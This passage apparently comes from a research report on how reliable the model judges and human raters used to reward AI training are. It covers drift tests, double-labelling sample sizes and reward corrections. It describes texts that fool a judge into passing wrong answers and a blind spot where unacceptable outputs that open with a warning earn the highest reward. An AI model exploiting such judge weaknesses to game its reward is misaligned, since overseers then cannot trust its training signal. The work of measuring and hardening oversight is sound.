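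The new labels reversed 27.5% of the original verdicts. Among the prompts originally labelled safe, annotators were more likely to find harm in those written to trick a model. Yet the new labels improved the resulting classifier only slightly, to an F1 score of 0.811. Adding the sentences about the user's aim raised the score to 0.822.

The researchers report no margin of error for these scores. For two similar models in the same study, it was about 0.012 in either direction, so the gain of 0.011 from the new labels could be mostly chance. At the median of 57 seconds each, the 1,946 annotations would take about 31 hours. The actual total was probably higher, because slow labels pull the average above the median. That is a modest amount of work for a small set of difficult prompts. The sentences about intent, which the annotators wrote in the same sitting, seem to have been as useful as the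 new verdicts.

### Judging the same outputs again

A developer can detect drift by keeping a fixed set of outputs and having raters judge it again at intervals, and whenever a provider updates a judge model. At MagicSchool, an update to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day. On a fixed set of 20 answers, that would mean a fall from about 19 passes to 2, and the team would have seen immediately that the change was in the judge rather than the product.

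Detecting smaller changes in a judge takes more reference outputs. If a judge's false-pass rate doubles from 10% to 20%, it will pass about 20 of 100 unacceptable reference outputs instead of 10, a difference near the limit of what chance could produce. A developer that wants to detect this needs at least 100 unacceptable reference outputs, and more if the judge's error rate may drift separately for different kinds of failure.

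A fixed set of items shows whether the rater has changed, but it becomes out of date as training changes the model, because the model stops producing outputs like those in the set. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend also measuring both of the rater's error rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training, to see whether the rater can still judge them. They also recommend separate tests with inputs designed to fool a model judge.

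### How many outputs need two labels?

To tell whether a judge disagrees with people more than people disagree with each other, a developer needs two people to label some of the same outputs. Researchers often have very few outputs labeled twice. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested a judge that decides whether a model gave in to a user's arguments. It had human labels for 152 answers, but two people labeled only 30 of them. Kappa was 0.395 between the two people and between 0.405 and 0.469 between people and the judge. The researchers attributed the disagreement to ambiguous answers rather than to a poor judge. But with 30 answers, about half of them flagged, the 95% margin of error on such a kappa is roughly 0.33 either way, so the judge could be much better or much worse than a second person.

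Rare failures make the problem worse. If two raters flag the same 2 outputs out of 100, kappa is 1. If one of them then changes one flag to a pass, they still agree on 99% of outputs, but kappa drops to 0.66. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* warns of this effect in its sets of 100 texts.

To estimate a kappa of about 0.5 to within 0.1, a developer needs two labels on each of roughly 300 outputs if raters flag half of them, or about 4,900 if they flag 2%. The developer can reduce the number of labels needed by oversampling likely failures and then weighting the results to represent ordinary traffic.

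*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows how enriching a sample with fabrications can reveal errors that a high agreement rate obscures. A system that checked whether citations were real, with a model judge as its last step, agreed with human labels 96% of the time, but calling every citation real would have done about as well on that sample. The researchers then drew a second sample of 150 with more fabrications and hid the system's evidence from the labeller. When the judge had overruled a stricter checker to call a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. Only 48 of the 60 citations the system called fabricated were actually fabricated. The worst results were for citations that the first checker had approved and the judge had never seen, where only 12 of 20 were real.

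Having two people label each output also helps show which way a judge errs. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) had two people label 741 facts from meeting summaries. Where they agreed, the judge disagreed with them 93 times and was too lenient in 84 of those cases. A developer could not have learned from the agreement rate alone that most of the errors were false passes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the judge matched the label on 84 to 96% of the answers where two people agreed for most questions, but on only 45% when it had to choose between four fine-grained outcomes.

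Labelling is easier to organise if each person judges only a few outputs. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a statistical test for approving judges when labels are collected this way. In simulations, it approved fewer than 5% of judges that were worse than the human annotators, even when each annotator had labelled only one item. The test needs more items when the labels are yes or no, as safety verdicts often are. Like every test based on human labels, it can't detect a bias that the annotators and the judge share.

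### Correcting the reward for known errors

A developer who knows how often an overseer errs can adjust the reward. Let r be 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, and let f be the false-pass rate. The standard correction is

corrected reward = (r − f) / J

For the overseer who passes 15% of unacceptable outputs and flags 10% of acceptable ones, J is 0.75. The corrected reward is 0.85 / 0.75 = 1.13 for a pass and −0.15 / 0.75 = −0.20 for a flag. Acceptable outputs then average 0.9 × 1.13 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 1, and unacceptable ones average 0, as they would under a perfect overseer. But the correction also multiplies the variance of the rewards by 1 / J², which is 1.8 here and 25 when J is 0.2.

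In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) applied a correction of this kind to training that compares several answers to each prompt. This training rescales the rewards for each prompt's answers, which would cancel a correction made beforehand, so they applied it afterwards. They estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples. The correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths and 1.5 on code.

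A less demanding version needs only the false-alarm rate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that estimated this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second checker. With real checkers, the method improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

These corrections assume that, for a given prompt, the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is acceptable, so they can't repair a blind spot. In the earlier example, the overseer had the same overall error rates but passed 96% of unacceptable outputs that opened with a warning. The correction raises the average reward for those outputs from 0.96 to (0.96 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 1.08, while acceptable outputs average 1. Unacceptable outputs with a warning still earn the most, and their lead over acceptable ones grows from 0.06 to 0.08.

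Gupta and Joshi report that the less demanding correction failed on wrong labels taken from a model's mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. No one has tested either version on errors that a model could learn to trigger.

### Trusted verdicts on some of the outputs

Errors that a model can trigger call for a better judge, or for better verdicts some of the time. One group in Gupta and Joshi's survey searched for short texts that made a judge approve wrong answers, then retrained the judge to resist them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false passes fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search found other texts that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31% of the time.

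Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using it at every tenth step was enough to rescue models that had stopped improving, though they learned more slowly. Preventing a collapse required it at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the rewarded word. Having a panel of human experts supply half the verdicts in a long training run would be prohibitively expensive.

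Choosing carefully which cases to label can reduce the cost of labelling. In another experiment from the survey, a model graded its own maths answers by majority vote, and the researchers bought correct labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked problems at random.
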